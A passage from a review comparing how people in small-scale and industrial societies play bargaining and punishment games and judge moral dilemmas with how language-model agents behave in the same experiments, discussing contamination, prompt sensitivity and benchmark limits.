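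The table compares the published counts with the field results from the 2005 article by Henrich and colleagues. The agents' average offer is the average of the divisions they agreed to propose, weighted by how often they agreed to each.

| Society | People's average offer | Agent's average offer | Offers people rejected | Offers of 10–30% the agent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 51 | 73% |
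| Orma | 44% | 58% | 2 of 56 | 72% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0 of 70 | 68% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 13 of 55 | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 21 | 54% |

The average human offers span 22 percentage points, while the agents' span about four, and their order is unrelated to the human one. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers in the field, yet their agent agreed to give away 60 per cent 75 times out of 100, more often than any other agent. As responders, the agents refused most low offers, even where people had accepted every offer. The Tsimane are the clearest test because they had received so many low offers in the field.

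Of these five agents, the Hadza agent refused low offers most often, as the Hadza themselves did. González Bonorino and colleagues write that it refused low offers significantly more often than both the Tsimane and the Machiguenga agents. Their pairwise tests support the claim for the Machiguenga (p = 0.001) but not for the Tsimane (p = 0.205).

The dictator results are even harder to interpret. The agents accepted 178 of 6,600 proposed divisions, or less than 3 per cent. A dictator in the actual game has to choose a division, so an agent that rejects nearly all of them has not shown how much it would give. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the rejections, since it asked whether the agent accepted an experimenter's proposal to give "at most" a certain sum. The Tsimane agent agreed to give nothing 21 times and the Hadza agent 7 times, although the Hadza were the less generous of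 the two in the field.

The "qualitative resemblance" in the paper is loose, because the researchers checked for three broad patterns: behaviour is not purely selfish, it varies between societies, and social and economic surroundings shape it. Almost any set of agents with different profiles would show the first two. The researchers also suggest that the high rejection rates might reflect the societies' growing contact with markets, which recent web pages would mention. This could be true, but the field data cannot test the method if both a match and a mismatch count as support for it.

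### Had GPT-3.5 already read the results?

The field studies are famous, so GPT-3.5's training text probably included accounts of them and their results, which is known as contamination. The results could also have reached the model through the profiles, if a search had turned up a page describing the games. The sources listed for the Hadza appear to be general descriptions of the people, but these could still mention a well-known experiment.

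González Bonorino and colleagues accept that their work fails a strict standard for such tests, which is that a model's training text must not contain the results used to check it. In the 2025 version, they wrote that the match with human studies "validates the potential" of language models in behavioural research. In the later version, they claim only a proof of concept on societies whose results were already public. They also note that mostly WEIRD writers produced the material behind the profiles, and propose using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the people themselves.

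Contamination normally makes a model look better than it is. Here the agents missed the published averages by up to 30 percentage points, so GPT-3.5 was evidently not reproducing them from its training data. It may still have learned a general pattern from that data, such as that the Hadza punish stingy offers, which could explain the one partial success in the table.

The Yanomami agent avoids the problem if nobody has published how the Yanomami play these games. It refused 91 per cent of low offers and, as dictator, agreed to only 4 of 1,100 divisions. Fieldwork could test these predictions. González Bonorino and colleagues say that a rigorous check would record the agent's answers before anyone visits the society.

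### SILICA

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, dealt with memory by changing the game so that the remembered answer no longer earned a good payoff, rather than by looking for a society the models had never read about. This test is part of SILICA, a set of five experiments that he ran in August 2026 on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The experiments are a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a group of bargaining games, a game of strategic guessing and one in which players must agree on a name. Each has a published human result for comparison and several versions, some of which change only the presentation while others change the payoffs.

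In the ultimatum game, two copies of the same model divided 100 points, usually in 300 separate games per model. The human benchmark was an average offer of 0.40 of the total. Bin Tareaf tested whether each model's average was close to 0.40, not just whether it differed significantly, and required the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely within 0.05 of zero. Only Qwen2.5-14B passed, with an average of 0.40. Seven models offered between 0.47 and 0.51, three offered between 0.20 and 0.22, and Qwen2.5-7B offered 0.60. No model matched the human average of 0.28 in the dictator game.

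Some models also responded to prompt changes that carried no information. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40. Such large effects were unusual. In the experiments where Bin Tareaf could test for significance, changes of presentation altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as a selfish persona or moral wording, did so in 56 of 111. But a researcher who used only one order would not know whether a model was cooperative or tended to pick the first action listed.

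### When refusing pays

In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, yet students often refuse offers below about 30 per cent. A model that does the same may be weighing fairness against points, or it may be reproducing descriptions of human behaviour from its training text. To test which, Bin Tareaf gave the responder a fixed 40 points for refusing. A responder that maximises points should then refuse any offer below 40, while one that follows the familiar human pattern will refuse only offers below about a third of the total. Their choices differ only for offers between 30 and 40.

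In the original design, the responder saw only the offers that its own copy made, and most models never made one in that range. An added version therefore gave every responder the same nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. Each offer came up twenty times with the 40-point payment and twenty times without it. These fixed offers show each model's acceptance threshold, the point at which it switches from refusing to accepting, whatever its copy would have offered.

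An overall rejection rate would hide this threshold. Suppose a responder sees each of the nine offers once and can earn 40 points by refusing. If it refuses the six offers below 40 and accepts the rest, its rejection rate is 67 per cent. A responder that refuses two offers in three at random has the same rate on average. A responder that accepts only the offers of 10, 20 and 25 also has the same rate, although its choices are close to the worst it could make. Distinguishing these three responders requires looking at their decisions on each offer.

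The twelve models reacted to the payment in six ways:

| Effect of the 40-point payment on the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused up to 37 and accepted from 40 | R1-Distill |
| Threshold moved in the right direction | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Threshold moved in the wrong direction | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B |
| Threshold stayed where it was | three models |
| Threshold appeared, but at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
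| No threshold with the payment | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama-3.1-8B |

R1-Distill, the only one of the twelve models trained specifically for reasoning, refused offers below 40 in more than 95 per cent of games. Qwen2.5-14B, the only model whose offers had matched the human average, lowered its threshold from 33 points to 10 when refusing became worthwhile. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. With the payment, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than if it had refused. Bin Tareaf reads this as a memorised boundary, because the model stopped refusing where humans usually do, not where the payoffs favoured accepting.

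That reading is plausible, but there is another. If a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing, as in the ordinary game, a generous responder might accept 33 points so that the other player can have 67. Qwen3-32B offers 49 points when it is the proposer, so it could be generous in this way. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B less well, since it accepted even 10 points instead of 40 but offers only 22 itself. Running the altered game with people would show how often human generosity produces such choices. Bin Tareaf used only published human data, which do not cover the altered game.

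### Nearness to a society

A model's average offer is weak evidence of which society it resembles. Anthropic's models offer 40 to 50 per cent, which is consistent with American students, the Orma, the Aché or the Au of Papua New Guinea. These groups differ more in how often they refuse offers, from never among the Aché to about a quarter of the time among the Au.

Comparing both offers and refusals leaves fewer societies that a model could match, but it can still mislead. Qwen3-8B offers 22 per cent and accepts whatever it gets, much like the Machiguenga, who also offered little and hardly ever refused. The 40-point version undermines this resemblance, because the model still accepts a small sum when refusing would pay four times as much. A villager who accepts a small sum because it is better than nothing would presumably refuse it in that case.

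Wang and colleagues found that decisions by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 varied much less than people's across five roles in four games. As a share of the possible range, the variation was 0.23 for people, 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o still passed their version of a Turing test in every game. The test compares one answer from the model with one from a person to see which is more typical of people. A model that always gives the most common human answer will do well on it, although no human group behaves so uniformly.

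A model can miss the human benchmark and still behave like people in some societies. Bin Tareaf notes that the experiments behind the benchmarks drew overwhelmingly on WEIRD samples, mostly at universities in Europe, North America and Israel. The Machiguenga, who offered 26 per cent on average, would fail his test, as would a model that made the same offer.

The dictator game gives somewhat firmer evidence because the models' behaviour there is more extreme. GPT-4o always gives half, well above the average gifts of 20 to about 32 per cent that Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 for students, the Hadza, the Orma and the Tsimane. But González Bonorino and colleagues cite another study in which Tsimane villagers gave 41 per cent on average and half was the most common gift. GPT-4o's choice is therefore common among some people, but none of these groups makes it as consistently. The only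 direct comparison with the small-scale societies among these studies used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

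## Who pays to punish, and do models punish as people do?

A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money so that a stingy proposer gets none. This is a form of costly punishment, paying from one's own earnings to reduce another player's. Researchers also study it in the public goods game, the common-pool game that the Orma treated like a village collection. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player does better by leaving the contributing to others. Paying taxes and keeping a shared well clean pose the same problem.

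### The cost of contributing and the cost of punishing

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version with four players who each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to contribute. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who contributed nothing:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

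A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, while the group receives 1.6 in total. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the fourth, whom economists call a free rider, earns 44. In a single round, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

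In the version with punishment, the players see what everyone contributed and can assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. The target does not learn who assigned the points. The free rider in the example gained 12 tokens by holding back (44 instead of 32), so four points would cancel the gain. But a contributor who pays for all four points ends the round with 20 tokens, while the other two contributors still have 24. A selfish player would therefore leave the punishing to someone else.

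Punishment can pay for itself over several rounds. If those four points persuade the free rider to contribute 20 tokens in the next round, the punisher gets 8 of them. In the last round, the punisher loses money because the free rider has no later round in which to contribute.

### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) used a third-party punishment game to test whether people will pay to punish unfairness towards someone else. The study was part of the second phase of the fieldwork on fairness, and the stakes were a day's wage. It included 1,762 adults from fifteen populations, among them Hadza foragers, Fijian villagers, city dwellers in Accra and people in Missouri.

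Suppose the stake is 100 dollars. Player 1 divides it with player 2, who has no say, and player 3 receives a separate 50 dollars. Player 3 can pay 10 dollars to take 30 from player 1. If player 1 keeps 90 dollars and gives 10, punishment leaves player 1 with 60 and player 3 with 40, while player 2 still has 10. Player 3 decided whether to punish each possible division before hearing the real one, so the researchers learned how people would respond to stingy divisions even where few players made them.

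In every population that played, more people punished as the division became less equal. When player 1 gave nothing, two thirds of all third parties were willing to pay to punish. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya.

Differences between populations accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the smallest gift that third parties would leave unpunished. Sex, age, schooling, household size, income and wealth together accounted for only 11 per cent, so they explain little of the gap between the Hadza and the Gusii. In the first phase, differences between societies accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in ultimatum offers. The populations and methods differed between the phases, but the figures suggest that societies differ more in whom they punish than in what they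 offer.

The Hadza results also suggest that willingness to punish is not a single trait. The Hadza often refused low offers made to themselves, but few would pay to punish someone who had been stingy to another person.

Henrich and colleagues tested the theory that generous habits evolve and survive only where selfish people risk punishment. If so, populations that punish more should also give more. The researchers compared the punishment results with gifts in the dictator game, where nobody can punish. For each additional 10 percentage points that third parties demanded for player 2, dictators gave 1.7 to 3.1 points more, depending on how the researchers adjusted for sample size and continent. This fits the theory, but a comparison of about a dozen averages cannot show that punishment made people generous.

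### Punishing people who contribute

In a public goods game, players can punish anyone, including people who gave more than they did. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. They chose students of similar age and social class, so any differences between cities were more likely to come from the societies. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

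Students in every city punished free riders to a broadly similar degree. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means paying to punish people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely did this, while students in some other cities punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders. The table lists eight of the cities in order of increasing antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

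| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when players could not punish each other, but little more than half as much when they could. Someone who tested a language model only on the game without punishment could not tell which of the two cities it resembled.

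Across the sixteen cities, average contributions when participants could punish were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Punishment raised contributions in eleven cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

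Punishment may fail in some cities because free riders learn little from it when people also punish contributors. In most cities, students who had contributed less than average and lost tokens for it contributed more in the next round. This effect was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment.

Revenge probably explains part of the antisocial punishment. Free riders did not know who had punished them, but could guess it was the people who contributed most. The more punishment students received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next. This pattern was clear in seven cities, weaker in two, and could have been due to chance in the other seven. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including a wish to finish ahead of the others, resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and suspicion of strangers who give too much. Henrich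 and colleagues had found signs of this last motive in 2006. In six of their fourteen non-student populations, people became more likely to refuse an ultimatum offer as it rose above half.

Herrmann and colleagues then compared the students' behaviour with survey data on how far people in each country condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and with an index of the rule of law, which covers such things as courts, police and crime. Students punished contributors more in countries where people condemned cheating less or where the rule of law was weaker. They punished free riders more where people condemned cheating more, but punishment of free riders had no clear relation to the rule of law. With only fifteen countries, and students from one or two cities in each, these correlations cannot show what causes antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment also varied with other national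 characteristics, such as individualism.

### Is costly punishment rare outside experiments?

The philosopher of social science Francesco Guala doubted that these games show how people cooperate in daily life. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2012) accepted a narrow reading of the experiments, in which they measure how inclined people are to punish under controlled conditions. He found almost no field evidence for the wide reading, in which they reproduce the process that keeps people cooperating in real communities.

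Guala's best data came from the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who had recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Most were only verbal. Wiessner estimated that 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, but she included broken friendships and the departure of a group member. Guala put the share in which punishers suffered material losses at or near zero.

He also retold a story from the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, a headman invited him to leave, and the group took all the meat from his huts. The punishment was severe, but the punishers acted together, risked little and ate the meat.

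Guala thought people punish so readily in experiments because they have no other way to show disapproval and their targets usually cannot retaliate. In the few experiments that allowed retaliation, players avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and punishment no longer raised cooperation.

In one of several commentaries published with the article, the political scientist Tim Johnson pointed out that a threat that works is seldom carried out, so a community could depend on costly punishment without an anthropologist ever seeing any. The point is sound, but it means that observation alone cannot settle the question. Johnson therefore cited an experiment in which researchers told American citizens that they would reveal to others whether each had voted. Turnout rose by about 8 percentage points. The result shows that people care what others think of them, but they give up very little by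 disapproving of a neighbour, so the result fits Guala's account at least as well.

The economist Nikos Nikiforakis described a closer test he had helped run in Athens. Experimenters littered or stood on the wrong side of an escalator in a central underground station. Bystanders reacted to 35 of 300 violations, and to only 4 per cent of those involving litter. In questionnaires, people explained that they feared retaliation. Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably matters outside the laboratory too.

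Joseph Henrich and Maciej Chudek conceded the most. They agreed that small-scale societies do not uphold norms through individuals punishing at their own expense, and noted that their own project had found little or no such punishment in communities of fewer than about 50 people. They argued that it matters more in larger societies, where measures of punishment in games correlate with national income and the rule of law.

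The narrow reading is enough to compare a model with a society, since both play the same game. But even a close match would not show how the model would enforce rules outside that game.

### Model agents in the public goods game

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave the game used by Herrmann and colleagues to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each group was four copies of the same model, and Teo compared them mainly with the students in St. Gallen.

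Without punishment, the students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed level or rose. Teo explains this using the level-k player from game theory, who thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do. He argues that the models choose a level based on the general type of game and do not revise it during play. When he told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token they gave, which is close to what people do. The model could adjust to others when asked about a single round, but its contributions did not decline over ten rounds as people's do.

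Punishment raised people's contributions in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but it slightly lowered the contributions of every model. The last two columns of the table show how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means agents punished high contributors more than low ones.

| Model size (billions) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Extra punishment per token, all rounds | Extra punishment per token, round 1 |
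|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three smaller models punished high contributors more than low contributors, while the largest model did the opposite. Teo found no sign of retaliation at any size. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next never exceeded 0.12.

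These results are less informative than they look. Most of the models already contributed so much without punishment that their contributions couldn't rise by twelve tokens, although that doesn't explain why they fell. The prompts, which Teo prints word for word, are a bigger problem. The contribution prompts contain no warning of punishment, and the punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions. An agent with no record of having been punished can't retaliate, so the lack of retaliation may come from the prompts rather than the models.

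The wording also mattered when Teo described the same punishment as "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment". The 7-billion-parameter model's contributions ended at 16.0 tokens with "fee", slightly above its result without any punishment, and at 12.6 with "punishment". No label gave consistently higher contributions across model sizes. The program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero for any reply it could not interpret, so the models may have punished more than the figures show. Teo treats the punishment of high contributors as a secondary finding that needs repeating.

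SILICA, Bin Tareaf's set of experiments on small open models, included the public goods game with the same 20-point endowment and 0.4 return. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about half, as people usually do. By the tenth round, when people have typically dropped to about 15 per cent, none of the models matched them. Seven contributed more than they had at the start, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. A simple rule of cooperating when others do is enough to produce the decline. A program that followed this rule went from contributing 48 per cent to 7 per cent, much as people do.

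When punishment was available, contributions in the last round fell significantly in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by about half the endowment. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of games. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment, with a correlation of −0.84. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Falling contributions may also have led agents to punish more, and a correlation across eleven models cannot separate the two explanations.

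Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, possibly because their groups had no free riders. In the ordinary game, every copy of Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half and every copy of Qwen3-8B contributed everything, and they may have done the same when punishment was available. Many Tsimane also declined to punish, but the similarity doesn't show that these models tolerate free-riding. Testing that would require putting them in a group with a player who free-rides.

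### A third party that always punishes

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested third-party punishment with agents built on GPT-4o. An agent watched a player with 10 dollars give nothing to a partner, and could pay 2 dollars to take 6 from that player. Without personas, every agent punished, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers. No population in the 2006 study was that uniform, although the rules differed slightly.

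The researchers then gave the agents personas with different backgrounds and personalities, and prompted them to think about what kind of person their partner was. With these changes, 64.8 per cent punished when a future partner would hear of it, and 48.9 per cent when nobody would. Cross and colleagues attribute the first figure partly to a wish for a good reputation and the second to a sincere dislike of unfairness, and offer both as predictions about people.

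However, part of the variation came from the researchers' persona prompt. It asked each agent to describe its approach to "trust and fairness" versus maximising its own payoff, which is close to asking whether it would punish. Different personas could raise or lower the punishment rate, so a rate close to some society's would not show that GPT-4o shares that society's norms. The uniform rate without personas is better evidence of the model's default behaviour, but it comes from one scenario and a 2024 model. Neither this study nor the two on public goods covers the leading models of late 2026.

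Cross and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which agents could pass on gossip about one another and, in one version, vote to exclude someone from a round. Like the group sanctions Guala found in the field, these burden the punisher little, and contributions were higher with them than without. In the game without sanctions, contributions showed the usual decline only after the researchers added a prompt asking for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings. With that prompt, exclusion also raised contributions above the level with gossip alone, as it does among people. Sanctions can therefore change models' contributions in the same direction as people's, at least when the models are given a description of the sanctions and told to think about earnings.

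### Similar results from different causes

Teo compared his agents with students in St. Gallen, where punishment works well. The agents would look less strange next to students in Riyadh or Athens, whose average contributions were 0.7 tokens lower with punishment than without. Three of the model sizes also punished high contributors, as students in those cities did. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that Qwen2.5 had picked up the norms of Riyadh or Athens.

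The agents do not seem to punish for the reasons people do, so that conclusion would be wrong. Students who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors most strongly in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The 7-billion-parameter model did so only over later rounds, but its prompt for punishing included no record of earlier punishment to avenge.

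The pattern also appeared in some models of the same family and not in others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model punished high contributors, the 3-billion model showed no preference, and the 32-billion model punished low contributors. It seems unlikely that one developer's training would give the 1.5-billion model the norms of Athens and the 32-billion model those of Boston. A simpler explanation is that some of the smaller models tend to write a larger number beside the player with the larger contribution. A researcher could test this by listing what each player kept instead of what they gave. If the explanation is right, the same model would then punish free riders.

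Revenge may not explain all antisocial punishment among people, since the link was unclear in seven of the sixteen cities. A model might share another motive, such as suspicion of generous strangers. If so, it should punish high contributors whether the prompt calls the punishment a fee or a deduction. It should also be wary of generosity in other games, for instance by refusing ultimatum offers far above half. Teo found that the models' choice of targets changed substantially with the label, which makes a stable motive of this kind unlikely.

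The same caution applies to a model that punishes the same people humans do. Qwen2.5-32B punished low contributors, as students in Boston did. The option to punish nearly doubled average contributions in Boston, but the model's last-round contributions fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5.

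## How do moral judgements vary across societies, and where do models fall?

Players in a public goods game choose how many tokens to keep, so the game does not test how people judge accidental harm. Outside the laboratory, people often have to decide how far a lack of intent excuses someone who caused harm, or whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Psychologists study such judgements with vignettes, short stories about an act that end with a question about it.

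### Accidents and intentions

Most psychologists believed that people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones, but nearly all the evidence came from large industrialised societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale: the Hadza and the Tsimane from the bargaining studies, the Himba cattle herders of Namibia, the Shuar of South America, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and villagers who fish and garden on Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

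Each story described one of four wrongs: hitting someone, taking another person's bag, poisoning a village well or breaking a food taboo. Each wrong had four versions. In one, the person acted on purpose. In another, they acted by accident, such as by tripping and striking someone or mistaking the bag for their own. The other two versions did not state the person's intention, but gave them either a reason to do the act, such as hostility toward the victim, or a reason not to, such as hoping to make a good impression.

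Participants heard one story in each version. They rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of the person. Stating an intention and supplying a motive had similar effects on the ratings, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into a single comparison of high and low intent.

Across all ten societies, the odds of a harsher rating were five times as high when an act was deliberate rather than accidental. For example, if half the listeners called an accidental act bad, about five in six would call the same act bad if it was deliberate. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, an increase that could be due to chance.

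The effect of intent on moral judgements differed greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while among the Himba and on Yasawa intent had no significant overall effect. Intent also made little or no difference to the Hadza for theft and poisoning, although participants across the societies rated these as the most harmful of the four acts. The effect varied most between societies for theft and hardly varied for the food taboo. One might have expected it to vary most for the food taboo, because earlier Western research had found that intentions matter least for taboos.

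Another set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. People in every society accepted self-defence and necessity (hitting someone who is in the way of a bucket needed to put out a fire). Insanity and honest mistakes, such as breaking up a fight that was only play, were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse on Yasawa. No society excused an attacker for sincerely believing that hitting the weak toughens them up.

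Yasawa lies in a region where anthropologists have described norms against speculating about other people's reasons. The excuses fit those norms fairly well, since a bystander can see an attack or a fire but has to guess whether someone held a mistaken belief. Barrett and colleagues mention the norms but did not design the study to test explanations. They also suggest that elaborate rules about intent may have developed in large societies, where third parties settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence.

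Each society had about 32 participants, so only about eight Himba heard the story of the deliberate poisoning and about eight heard the accidental one. The combined comparison of high and low intent still has only about sixteen people in each group for each wrong. The broad contrast between Los Angeles and Yasawa is therefore more reliable than the result for any one story.

The ratings may also combine blame with other concerns. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet these people understand that the couple meant no wrong. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are thinking about both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. A villager who rates the accidental poisoning of a well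 as very bad may likewise be thinking about the damage to the water supply as well as who is to blame.

### How models weigh intent

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives these stories to language models, so we do not know where a model would fall between Los Angeles and Yasawa. The most similar experiments vary other features of an act, and their human participants do not come from small-scale societies.

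*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to fill in templates for moral dilemmas. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and residents lose a place they love during the work. The researchers varied whether the harm was a means to the good result or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acted or failed to stop a colleague. GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Claude 2.1 and a hundred people from an online panel then rated how permissible the conduct was and whether Noor intended the harm.

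Both people and models judged the conduct less permissible, and the harm more intentional, when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable. Both models also tended to rate conduct as less permissible when they rated the harm as more intentional, though this correlation was weaker than in people. This suggests that the models connected intention with wrongness. But Noor always knows what she is doing, so the study cannot show how much the models would excuse an accident, which is what the ten societies differed on.

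*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B on eight published studies of moral and legal judgement. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's overall, but the models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. If they also exaggerate the effect of intent, models would separate accidents from deliberate acts even more sharply than people in Los Angeles do. This is a guess, but rerunning the ten-society stories with models could easily test it.

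Such a rerun would need to make sure that the model responds to a story's meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models matched people's ratings of published moral vignettes but diverged from them when rewording changed the meaning. Changing whether someone takes a bag on purpose or by mistake is this kind of rewording.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares how people and models judge patients' responsibility for their behaviour and then allocate care. The models judged responsibility much as people did but did not act on it in the same way. A model might therefore agree with people in Los Angeles that an accident deserves less blame and still recommend the same penalty as for a deliberate act. Barrett and colleagues found that people's ratings of badness, punishment and reputation closely tracked one another, but researchers cannot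 assume the same of models.

### The Moral Machine

Far more research has tested models on sacrifice dilemmas, in which someone will die and the participant chooses who. The largest human dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and clicked the outcome they preferred. The site opened in June 2016, was eventually available in ten languages, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

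The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six concerned the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer of them, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and of high or low social status. The others were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues estimated how much it changed a character's chance of survival:

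effect of youth = chance of sparing the young − chance of sparing the old

Worldwide, the chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. When one group is young and the other old, the two chances add up to 1, so people spared the young about 75 per cent of the time. People also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and to save more lives, but their preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak.

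Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combined Latin America with France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. The Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more than the others did, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters differed more in the strength of their preferences than in their direction.

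People in countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey gave answers more similar to those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries more strongly favoured high-status characters.

These patterns are good evidence that the answers are not just noise, but visitors chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not match any country's population and probably resembles the internet users most interested in driverless cars. Tens of millions of responses make the averages precise, but they don't make the sample representative.

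### Three trolleys in 42 countries

The website also offered the older dilemmas behind the Moral Machine. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three of them. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway trolley from five workers to a track where it will kill one. In Loop, the diverted trolley also kills one worker, but here his body stops it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path.

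On average across the 42 countries, 81 per cent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but the acceptance rates varied. People in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than Americans did, although other Asian countries differed widely from one another.

Acceptance of sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes people seem less trustworthy, which hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

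*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five in trolley problems, although one might expect people in small, close-knit communities to reject it. A model that readily accepts this sacrifice therefore does not necessarily reflect Western moral reasoning. The order in which a model accepts Switch, Loop and Footbridge would not help to place it either, because acceptance followed the same order in every country.

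### Trolley problems in 107 languages

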